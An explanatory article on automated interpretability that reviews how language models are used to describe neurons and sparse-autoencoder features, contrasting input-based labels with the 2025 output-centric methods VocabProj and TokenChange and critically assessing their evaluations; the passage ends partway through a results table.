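# Output-centric feature descriptions in automated interpretability

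## Describing neurons by the text that activates them, 2023 to 2024

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to write short descriptions of the internal parts of another. A large model has hundreds of thousands of these parts, too many for people to inspect one by one. A label such as "mentions of pizza" lets researchers search through them and choose which to study, edit or switch off. In 2023 and 2024, researchers based most of these labels only on the text that activates a part. The team that started this input-based method pointed out in 2023 that such labels leave out what the part does to the model's output. In January 2025, five researchers argued that labels should also cover this effect, and proposed "output-centric" descriptions to do so.

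### When a neuron is active, and what it does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. In the sentence "It was late.", the last token is the full stop, and its vector will produce high logits for "We" and "The" and a low one for "banana".

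Much of what a layer adds to the residual stream comes from the neurons in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. The weights that determine when a neuron is active are therefore separate from those that determine its effect on the stream.

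In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could be part of a sentence counter. The texts that activate it would contain full stops in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine how the neuron affects the model's output, for instance by steering, which means changing the activation while the model runs and observing how its writing changes.

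Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so any short label for them is wrong some of the time. Partly for this reason, researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the vector space with its own activation. Both single neurons and SAE directions are called "features".

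### OpenAI's pipeline

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 received these texts as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

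The team then needed a way to grade 307,200 explanations without reading them. In simulation scoring, a second run of GPT-4 is given the explanation and some new text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. If the explanation of the full-stop neuron is "full stops", the simulator predicts a high value at each full stop and nothing elsewhere, so the score is close to 1. Because the score only compares activations, it would be the same whether the neuron's role is capitalising or counting.

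Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of 0.8 or more, but described most of them as not very interesting and reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human ones. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147. When the team searched the same layer for directions that fit a good explanation, adjusting the direction and the explanation in turn, the average rose to 0.718. This suggested early on that single neurons might be the wrong thing to label.

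OpenAI also acknowledged a limit that better scores would not remove. The method treats a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text, "without saying anything about its downstream effects".

The team had tried a test that does involve the output. In ablation scoring, the researcher overwrites the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out, the score is

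*ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)*

where *D* is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the overwriting. The numerator uses the simulator's guesses and the denominator uses the neuron's average activation at every token. A score of 1 means that the guesses leave the output as it was, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard of the two. It was expensive, however, and the team found the plain correlation a reasonable proxy, so it mostly used that.

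Ablation scoring uses the output to grade a description of the input, so it anticipates the 2025 proposal less than it appears to. "Active on full stops" would get an excellent ablation score without telling a reader whether the neuron contributes to capitalisation or to counting. Two other parts of the 2023 work come closer. The contributions list in Bills and colleagues credits Dan Mossing with experiments on "next token explanations", so the team had at least considered what follows an activation. OpenAI's released data also included, for every neuron, the tokens its output weights most strongly promote, which can be computed by multiplying those weights by the unembedding matrix. These tokens could have been used to write an output-based label, but the standard prompt to GPT-4 did not include them.

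*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) later applied a harsher version of the ablation test. Researchers explained the neurons of a sparse MLP inside a language model, then replaced all of their activations with a second model's predictions, based on the explanations and the surrounding text. This raised the language model's prediction error about as much as replacing the sparse MLP's output with zeros. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results. Small errors in thousands of explanations may add up in a way that testing one neuron at a time does not reveal, but merely matching an output of zeros is still a poor result.

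### The 2023 audit

A few months after OpenAI's release, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored 0.8 or above on OpenAI's own measure, roughly the top 0.6%, and randomly sampled 300 of them.

They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the explanation and on no other. To find strings that fit but leave the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find strings that activate the neuron but don't fit, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits. A manual check found more than 95% of the resulting sentences valid.

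Precision was 0.64, meaning that neurons were active on about two thirds of the strings that fitted their explanations. Recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the strings that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels are informative, but they are wrong often enough that Huang and colleagues thought it risky to build on them.

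More surprisingly, GPT-4's score did not help separate good labels from bad ones. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This result calls for some caution because all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. But these high-scoring labels are the ones a user would trust most.

A wrong explanation can get a high score. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method scores an explanation on ten excerpts, five from the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right, so the mistake shows only if "2001" appears in at least one of the random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 5*p* for small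 *p*. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is about half a percent, and the false explanation will very probably get a perfect score. Testing the neuron on sentences written to include "2001" reveals the error immediately.

The other half of the audit was about cause. A neuron can be active whenever a year appears without the model relying on it to work with years. To test for reliance, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which goes like this:

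1. Choose a task that the model performs without error, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the activation of the neuron under test.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded value.

If the model gets the year from this neuron, its answer should change to 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not use the neuron for this task, regardless of the neuron's label.

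They applied the test to groups of neurons with similar explanations, covering numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for 27% of OpenAI's labels. The tasks included converting miles, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as expected. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the difference was modest.

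A third ranking, by how closely each neuron's real activations tracked the concept, did far better than either. That ranking also looks only at when neurons are active, so in these tasks activations on input text did carry information about which neurons the model relies on, and GPT-4's explanations left out much of it. Treating single neurons as the unit of explanation was also a problem, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. They also doubted that natural language was a good medium for explanations. More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella.

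### New units and better selection in 2024

Others later applied OpenAI's method to new models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page called *oai_token-act-pair* that shows explanations of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2B, which newer models such as GPT-4o wrote using OpenAI's default prompts. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) changed the explanation prompt to show each excerpt as ordinary text with the active tokens marked, instead of OpenAI's columns of tokens and numbers, and later pipelines did the same.

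The research lab Transluce took the input-based method furthest. In October 2024 Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at under five cents each. They relied mainly on selection. For each neuron they generated 25 candidate descriptions by varying the excerpts in the prompt, scored each candidate with a small model trained to simulate activations, and kept the highest-scoring one. Selection can make a large difference. For one neuron, four of the five sample candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while the fifth, about word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. On 100 neurons the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could use the score to revise each description. The 2025 paper uses this method as a baseline under the name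 MaxAct++.

Selecting descriptions by score improves whatever the score measures, and this score again came mostly from top-activating text. Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating excerpts and added five random ones to penalise descriptions that are too broad. By the "2001" arithmetic, five random excerpts will rarely penalise a description whose error concerns a rare word. Choi and colleagues did report from pilot work that steering needs precise descriptions, which also rule out related contexts where the feature plays no part.

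### Features with no pattern in the input

Other features were hard to describe because the text that activated them had nothing obvious in common. In July 2024 the open-source research group EleutherAI ran its own pipeline on SAE features and found one, in a small model called Pythia, that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The explainer model, Llama 3 70B, could not find a pattern in the excerpts. The prompt also listed the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, found by multiplying its vector by the unembedding matrix. These were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, and with that list Llama revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

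EleutherAI distinguished input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, whose effect on the prediction is easy to describe even when their activations look like noise. It acknowledged that the distinction is blurry. Adding information to the prompt, including the tokens a feature promotes, did not significantly raise explanation scores. This is limited evidence against using output information, because the scores measured how well an explanation picks out activating text, and an explanation like "promotes female pronouns" helps little with that even when it is true. EleutherAI concluded that such explanations need a causal test.

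In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for describing some features by their effect on the model's output. The pattern in the output may be simple even when the computation that triggers the feature is too complicated to put into words, a difference that should grow as models get more capable. Also, anyone who wants to steer a model needs to know what a feature causes. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its activations have no simple description, and a judge model using the label written from them scored only 0.6 at separating activating from non-activating text, where guessing gives 0.5.

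Their test, intervention scoring, starts from the same prompt twice. The model continues it once as normal and once with the feature's activation changed. A second model, the scorer, then reads each continuation, and the researchers compute how probable it finds the proposed interpretation *z* afterwards:

*S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]*

If the changed text is full of words about reputation, "reputation" becomes a more probable interpretation and *S* goes up. But a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities.

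They compared these scores with scores from fuzzing, an input-based test in which the scorer has to tell excerpts with the right tokens marked from excerpts with the wrong ones marked. The correlation was slightly negative. Features whose input-based labels scored poorly were slightly more likely to have effects that were easy to describe, and many that an ordinary pipeline would have left unexplained could be interpreted by their effects. Real SAE features scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, and the interpretations beat randomly assigned ones, so the test does measure something real. It is harder to say how common features that can be interpreted this way are, because the experiment covered only one late layer of one model, where features would be expected to lie close to the output.

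Paulo and colleagues wrote and graded one set of interpretations using inputs and a separate set using effects. EleutherAI had put both kinds of evidence into one prompt but graded the result only on inputs. Neither design could test whether a single description based on both kinds of evidence does better on both tests. The 2025 paper was designed to make that comparison.

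## The January 2025 proposal to describe features by their effect on output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions from the inputs that activate a feature, from the feature's effect on output, and from both combined. They gave each description an input test and an output test. Two of the five authors had already worked on parts of the problem, Atticus Geiger on the 2023 audit and Mor Geva on how single neurons change a model's predictions. A revised version of the paper appeared in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

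### Three objections to input-only descriptions

The authors' main objection is that a feature's role in a model includes what it causes. One of their examples is a feature that is active on phrases such as "a full out bidding war" and "triumphs on the financial side". An explainer model given these phrases describes the feature as related to bidding and competition, but the tokens the feature promotes are "war", "wars" and their equivalents in other languages. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "culture war". Someone who amplified this feature to make a model write about auctions would probably get text about war instead.

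A description also depends on which texts the researcher searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, an older Google language model. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated it began with a date, and in novels they described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these datasets would have supported a confident label. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

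Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same check on random directions in BERT's vector space, which need not correspond to anything meaningful. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common.

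This is strong evidence against trusting a pattern from one dataset, but it doesn't by itself favour describing features by their effect on output. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets instead. Their results are also for whole-sentence vectors in BERT, and the problem may be larger or smaller for SAE features in newer models.

The third objection is the amount of computation required, which grows as more datasets are searched. MaxAct, the standard input-centric method, requires running the model over a large body of text and recording the activations of every feature. If the text that activates a feature is rare or not public, the search may never find it. Researchers then call the feature "dead", although it might be active on text they did not try. The two output-centric methods need little or no text.

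### Keys, values and the logit lens

The idea of reading a neuron's effect from its weights goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

*output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ*

Here *x* is the block's input vector and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. They called the weights that determine when neuron *i* is active its key, *kᵢ*, and the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream its value, *vᵢ*.

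One test of whether keys and values are related used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Multiplying each value by the model's unembedding matrix showed which token scored highest for that value. The test compared this token with the actual next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random. For one value in layer 15, the top token was "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its key continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".

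The poor match in lower layers may mean that those layers represent information differently from the last layer. Multiplying any layer's vector by the output matrix assumes that all layers share one vector space, which Geva and colleagues themselves called naive.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what a single neuron does to the prediction. Suppose a neuron has activation *m* and value *v*, and token *t* has the output vector *e*. Adding *mv* to the stream multiplies the token's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, by

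*exp(m · (e · v))*

The activation *m* changes with the text, but the weights alone determine *e · v*, so a researcher doesn't need to run the model to rank the whole vocabulary by how much a neuron promotes each token.

To test whether these rankings mean anything to people, graduate students looked for themes in the 30 highest tokens for each value. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens belonged to a theme, against 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Themes appeared in all layers, including the lower ones where values had failed to predict the next word. The rankings were also useful for steering. Increasing the weight of only ten values cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

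The logit lens, introduced in 2020, uses the same multiplication. It multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the unembedding matrix to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This often gives sensible words because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists vocabulary projection as a tool for residual streams, attention heads, neurons and SAE features.

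### VocabProj

VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, is the logit lens applied to a single feature's vector, as the authors explain in a blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. For a feature *f* with vector *v_f*, they compute

*w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)*

*W_U* is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model applies to its residual stream just before unembedding. The explainer model, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in *w*, with instructions to ignore noise and write one specific sentence about their common theme.

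For a neuron, *v_f* is the value vector from its output weights. An SAE feature has two candidate vectors, one from the encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and one from the decoder, which turns the active features back into a vector for the model. The decoder vector is the natural choice because it determines what the feature adds to that vector. Similarly, the unembedding matrix is the natural choice over the embedding matrix, which is for input tokens.

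Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the options. In a trial on 140 SAE features, decoder vectors generally gave better descriptions than encoder vectors. With the unembedding matrix, for example, 27% of the Llama-3.1 8B descriptions passed when they came from the decoder and 14% when they came from the encoder. In a larger trial on 700 features, the unembedding matrix beat the embedding matrix by two to seven percentage points across the three models. The confidence intervals overlapped in every case, so the theoretical reason for the choice is stronger than the experimental one. Both trials used the input-based evaluation, which is a strange way to choose between versions of an output-centric method.

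VocabProj can only describe what tokens can express. If a feature tracks something like a token's position in the text, its highest-scoring tokens may have no useful theme. The descriptions also don't distinguish between promoted and suppressed tokens, so "concepts related to time" could describe a feature that makes words about time less likely.

### TokenChange

TokenChange measures the effect by running the model:

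1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model on them and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Run it again with the feature clamped, meaning fixed, at a high activation value, and record the logits again.
4. For each vocabulary token, average the change in its logit over all prompts and positions.

Each average covers 1,024 positions, from 32 prompts of 32 tokens each. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

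Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj "correlative" and say that TokenChange "causally intervenes". VocabProj compares the feature's vector with the vectors of output tokens, and a close match suggests that the feature promotes those tokens. But in a running model, later layers may strengthen, cancel or transform what the feature adds, and TokenChange includes these effects. The two methods should differ most for features in early layers, because the most processing follows them, and least for features near the output.

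A vector may even change a model's behaviour without projecting onto the relevant words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues this of function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a particular task.

TokenChange forces the feature to be active in random text, where it might normally be inactive, so it measures what the feature can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Averaging over 1,024 unrelated positions also hides effects that depend on context. If a feature promotes "year" only after the word "election", few random prompts will reveal it.

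### Combining the two sides

Two ensembles combine the methods. In Ensemble Raw, the explainer model receives all the evidence at once: the five sentences that most activate the feature, with activations marked token by token, and the tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange. It is prompted to describe in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered. In Ensemble Concat, each method produces its own description, and the final description joins them together. Language-model summaries of the separate descriptions performed worse in every case.

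Feature 5635, from an SAE with about 16,000 features on the layer-19 MLP of Google's Gemma-2 2B, shows what a combination can add. The words that most activate it include "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". The tokens it promotes include "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The three methods described it as follows:

| Method | Description of feature 5635 |
|---|---|
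| MaxAct | Political events and milestones |
| VocabProj | Units of time such as days, weeks and months, probably for scheduling or planning events |
| TokenChange | Time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, along with some programming or markup elements |

None of these quite describes the feature. In the blog post, the authors suggest that the feature is active on events and promotes words for when they happen, as in "election year" or "inauguration day". VocabProj's mention of scheduling looks like a guess by the explainer model, which was given a list of time words without the contexts where they would appear. TokenChange's description has the same theme but includes some noise.

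Ensemble Concat would give a reader all three descriptions and leave the reader to make the connection. Ensemble Raw gives the explainer model the evidence to make it, but the model may still miss it.

### The input-based evaluation

Each description then goes through two pass-or-fail tests. In the input-based evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. The researchers run all ten through the model that contains the feature, record the feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence, and average these values within each set. The description passes if the first set has the higher average.

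This is much more lenient than the 2023 audit, which counted every string where a neuron and its explanation disagreed. If a feature doesn't activate on any of the neutral sentences, a single activating sentence out of five is enough for a pass. The prompt also specifies neutral sentences that are completely unrelated to the description, so a description that is far too broad can pass.

The test has no single chance level. Suppose the description has nothing to do with the feature, so that neither set of sentences has an advantage. If at least one of the ten sentences activates the feature, the activating set will have the higher mean about half the time. If none of them does, both means are zero and the description fails, because zero is not greater than zero. If a fraction *s* of ordinary sentences activates the feature, and the sentences are independent, this gives

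*chance of passing ≈ ½ × [1 − (1 − s)¹⁰]*

The chance is about 0.5% for a sparse SAE feature that is active in one sentence in a thousand, about 33% for one active in a tenth of sentences, and approaches 50% for one active in nearly all of them.

Neurons tend to be at the high end of this range. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. If a neuron has an independent 10% chance of being active on each token, it will be active somewhere in a 20-token sentence about 88% of the time. A pass rate of 60% would therefore be only slightly better than chance for many neurons but very good for sparse SAE features, so comparing their pass rates directly would be misleading.

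### The output-based evaluation

The output-based evaluation tests whether a description helps to recognise text written under the feature's influence. The researchers clamp the feature at four values and, at each value, have the model continue three short openings, such as "I think" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens each, which gives 12 texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by clamping two randomly chosen features. A judge model then reads the description and all three sets and picks the set that fits best. The description passes if the judge picks the set produced with the described feature, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro in the January version and GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, in the revised one.

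Choosing the clamping values takes some care, because the same value might barely affect one feature's output and turn another's into nonsense. The team therefore fixed the size of the effect, as Paulo and colleagues had done, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the next token, this is

*KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]*

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, if *Q* gives two tokens an equal chance and *P* gives one of them 84%, the divergence is about 0.25. At 95% it is about 0.5.

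The researchers compared the steered and normal models' next-token predictions, averaged over the openings, and looked for clamping values that produced divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. Each target has one positive and one negative solution, giving four values. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features. The results were similar, but the text got worse. At the higher setting, for example, a feature about purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over.

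Negative clamping reverses a feature's direct effect, so if a feature suppresses words about time, negative values will tend to promote them. This partly makes up for descriptions that don't distinguish promotion from suppression. For other features, the negative texts may not help the judge much. In the paper's example of a feature about "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", all six positive texts mention an epidemic, a crisis or an emergency, while the negative ones are about things like films and prices. The kinds of SAE features tested also never have negative activations in normal use, so half of the texts come from a state the model would not reach by itself.

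Like the input test, this one is fairly easy to pass. The description only has to fit the right set of texts better than it fits the sets from two random features, which will usually be about something else. "Time periods" could easily be enough to identify feature 5635, even though it omits the connection with events. The test also suits TokenChange particularly well, since both involve clamping the feature and observing how the model's output changes.

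## What the 2025 experiments found

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested their methods on features from Google's Gemma-2 2B, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, and GPT-2 small. For all but the instruction-tuned Llama, they used SAE features, drawing 40 at random from every layer of each SAE. This gave 4,160 features for Gemma-2, 2,560 for Llama-3.1 and, in the revised paper, 2,880 for GPT-2. Some of the SAEs work on the residual stream and others on MLP layers, which made a large difference to the results. For the instruction-tuned Llama, they used individual MLP neurons, 80 per layer and 2,560 in total.

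GPT-4o mini was the explainer model throughout. For SAE features, the team used Neuronpedia's existing MaxAct descriptions. To check that this was fair to MaxAct, they wrote their own descriptions for 1,080 features from the same activation data. Their descriptions passed the input-based evaluation 48% of the time and Neuronpedia's passed 46% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

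It is less clear which model judged the output-based evaluation. The two versions of the paper name different judges, but scores such as VocabProj's 56.5% on Gemma's residual features are identical in both. Switching judges would almost certainly have changed some of these scores.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input score first. A judge guessing at random would pass 33% on the output test. The 95% margins of error are all below three percentage points. Both ensembles combine all three methods.

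| Method | Gemma-2 residual SAE | Gemma-2 MLP SAE | Llama-3.1 residual SAE | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Ensemble Raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
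| Ensemble Concat | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

### Single methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct wins the input test and the output-centric methods win the output test "across all models and feature types". The claim about the input test is well supported. MaxAct's lead over the better of the two output-centric methods ranges from 6.5 points on Gemma's residual features to 31 points on Llama's MLP SAE features.

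The evidence that output-centric methods do better on output is weaker. Their largest lead over MaxAct on these models is 9 points, on Llama's neurons. On Llama's residual features, TokenChange only ties with MaxAct, and VocabProj does almost 8 points worse. On GPT-2's residual features, MaxAct scores 44.1% against their 42.8% and 43.4%, although that gap is too small to mean much. The two methods usually outperform MaxAct on output, but the first author's blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, overstates this by saying that they "consistently outperform MaxAct".

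On Gemma's MLP features, both MaxAct and VocabProj are close to guessing. To see how close, suppose that the judge either recognises the right set of texts from the description or picks one of the three blindly. If *p* is the pass rate, the share of descriptions that really helped is

*(p − 1/3) / (2/3)*

For MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange, this gives about 3%, 6% and 10% on Gemma's MLP features, and 24%, 35% and 32% on its residual features. Ensemble Concat, which has the best output scores on Gemma, helps with only about half of the residual features and a quarter of the MLP features. Output-centric descriptions are therefore better guides to steering Gemma than MaxAct descriptions, but they are still poor guides for a typical MLP feature. MaxAct and VocabProj do better on Llama's MLP SAE features, at 49.6% and 48.2%, but these scores are well below those for Llama's residual features.

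The paper suggests that MLP features may be harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. This can't be the whole explanation, since the clamping values were chosen to give every feature about the same size of effect on the next-token predictions. The effects of MLP features may be harder to sum up in a sentence, or the stronger clamping they need may produce less coherent text.

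VocabProj's output scores are lower in early layers and gradually improve with depth. This is expected, since the method doesn't account for what later layers do.

The results for Llama's residual features were unusual. MaxAct descriptions, which are written only from activating text, helped the judge pick the right steered text 72% of the time, but only 30% of them led to sentences that activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. So descriptions written from inputs can sometimes capture a feature's effect on output quite well.

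### What the ensembles add

The strongest support for the paper's proposal comes from Gemma, where Ensemble Raw beats every individual method by 5 to 10 points on both tests, for both residual and MLP features. On Llama's residual features, MLP SAE features and neurons, no ensemble beats every individual method on both tests, although the blog post generalises the Gemma finding to all the results. On the neurons, VocabProj by itself has the highest output score, four points above Ensemble Raw.

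MaxAct++ has the highest input score on those neurons, an exception that Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out. They attribute it to the fact that the method is optimised to describe what activates a feature. Choosing the best of several MaxAct descriptions raised the input score by 4.2 points, while adding both lists of output tokens to MaxAct's data raised it by 0.6. Someone who only wants to know when a neuron is active would do better to generate more candidate descriptions.

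The team also tried ensembles of two methods, which help to show where the gains come from. These are the scores for Gemma's residual features:

| Data given to the explainer model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 | 52.0 |
| MaxAct + TokenChange | 67.0 | 61.9 |
| VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| All three | 66.6 | 64.9 |

Adding either list of tokens to the activating text raises the input score by about 10 points, and adding both raises it no further. On the output score, VocabProj and TokenChange together reach 63.0% without any activating text, and including that text adds only two points. MaxAct with VocabProj scores lower on output than VocabProj alone. The output gain therefore comes mostly from combining the two output-centric methods, and the best evidence for combining inputs with outputs is the improvement in the input score.

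One possible reason that output tokens help to predict activations is that many features promote the same kinds of words that activate them, so the tokens give the explainer model a second clue. Another is that the ensemble descriptions are longer. For the input test, Gemini is told to write sentences that include the description's words, and a single activating token in five sentences can be enough for a pass, so a longer description has more chances to pass.

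Gur-Arieh and colleagues use description length to explain why Ensemble Raw does better on the input evaluation and Ensemble Concat on the output evaluation. They suggest that a longer description should help Gemini find an activating token, while a concise one is easier to match to steered text. This explanation requires Ensemble Raw's descriptions to be longer, but Ensemble Concat's seem to be longer, because it joins three finished descriptions, while the prompt for Ensemble Raw asks for one or two concise sentences.

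The Ensemble Concat results are also good evidence that making a description longer doesn't help by itself. Ensemble Concat contains the entire MaxAct description, yet its input score on Gemma's MLP features is 31.6%, against 50.4% for MaxAct. Gemini writes only five activating sentences, and it probably bases some of them on words that the feature promotes but does not respond to.

Some of the 10-point gain could well come from the wording of the prompt. Neuronpedia's MaxAct descriptions come from a version of OpenAI's 2023 prompt, while Ensemble Raw uses a new one with its own worked example. The paper lists sensitivity to the choice of prompt among its limitations. Running the new prompt on activating text alone would separate its effect from that of the output tokens.

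### Literal words and human checks

The judge's instructions in the output test may also have favoured VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, which are written from lists of words that steering tends to make more common. The judge was told to choose the set of texts in which the description's "literal words" or themes occur more often, and was warned that the texts may be noisy but contain keywords from the description. For feature 5635, the label "days, weeks and months" gives the judge exact words to look for. "Says when an event takes place" describes the feature better but might share fewer words with the texts.

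Some of this word matching is legitimate, because a description of a feature's effect should predict which words will appear. The instructions also didn't guarantee that the output-centric methods would win, since MaxAct was competitive on Llama's residual features under the same prompt. But on Gemma the output-centric methods lead MaxAct by only 2 to 7 points, and a modest preference for shared words could produce a gap of that size. A judge instructed to ignore exact word matches would give a cleaner comparison.

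For the revised paper, human annotators assessed three methods' descriptions of 100 features, for both inputs and outputs. With 100 features, the margin of error on a pass rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to reveal that an automated judge is badly wrong, but not to confirm differences as small as those between MaxAct and the output-centric methods.

The authors acknowledge that the output-based evaluation is "fairly noisy" and say they compensated with large samples and several prompts. This reduces random error but would not remove a consistent preference for descriptions that share words with the steered text.

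### How often the two kinds of description agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read 100 pairs of MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions themselves, half for residual features and half for MLP features, all from Gemma's smaller SAEs. They sorted the pairs by how the two descriptions relate:

| Relation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions name much the same thing |
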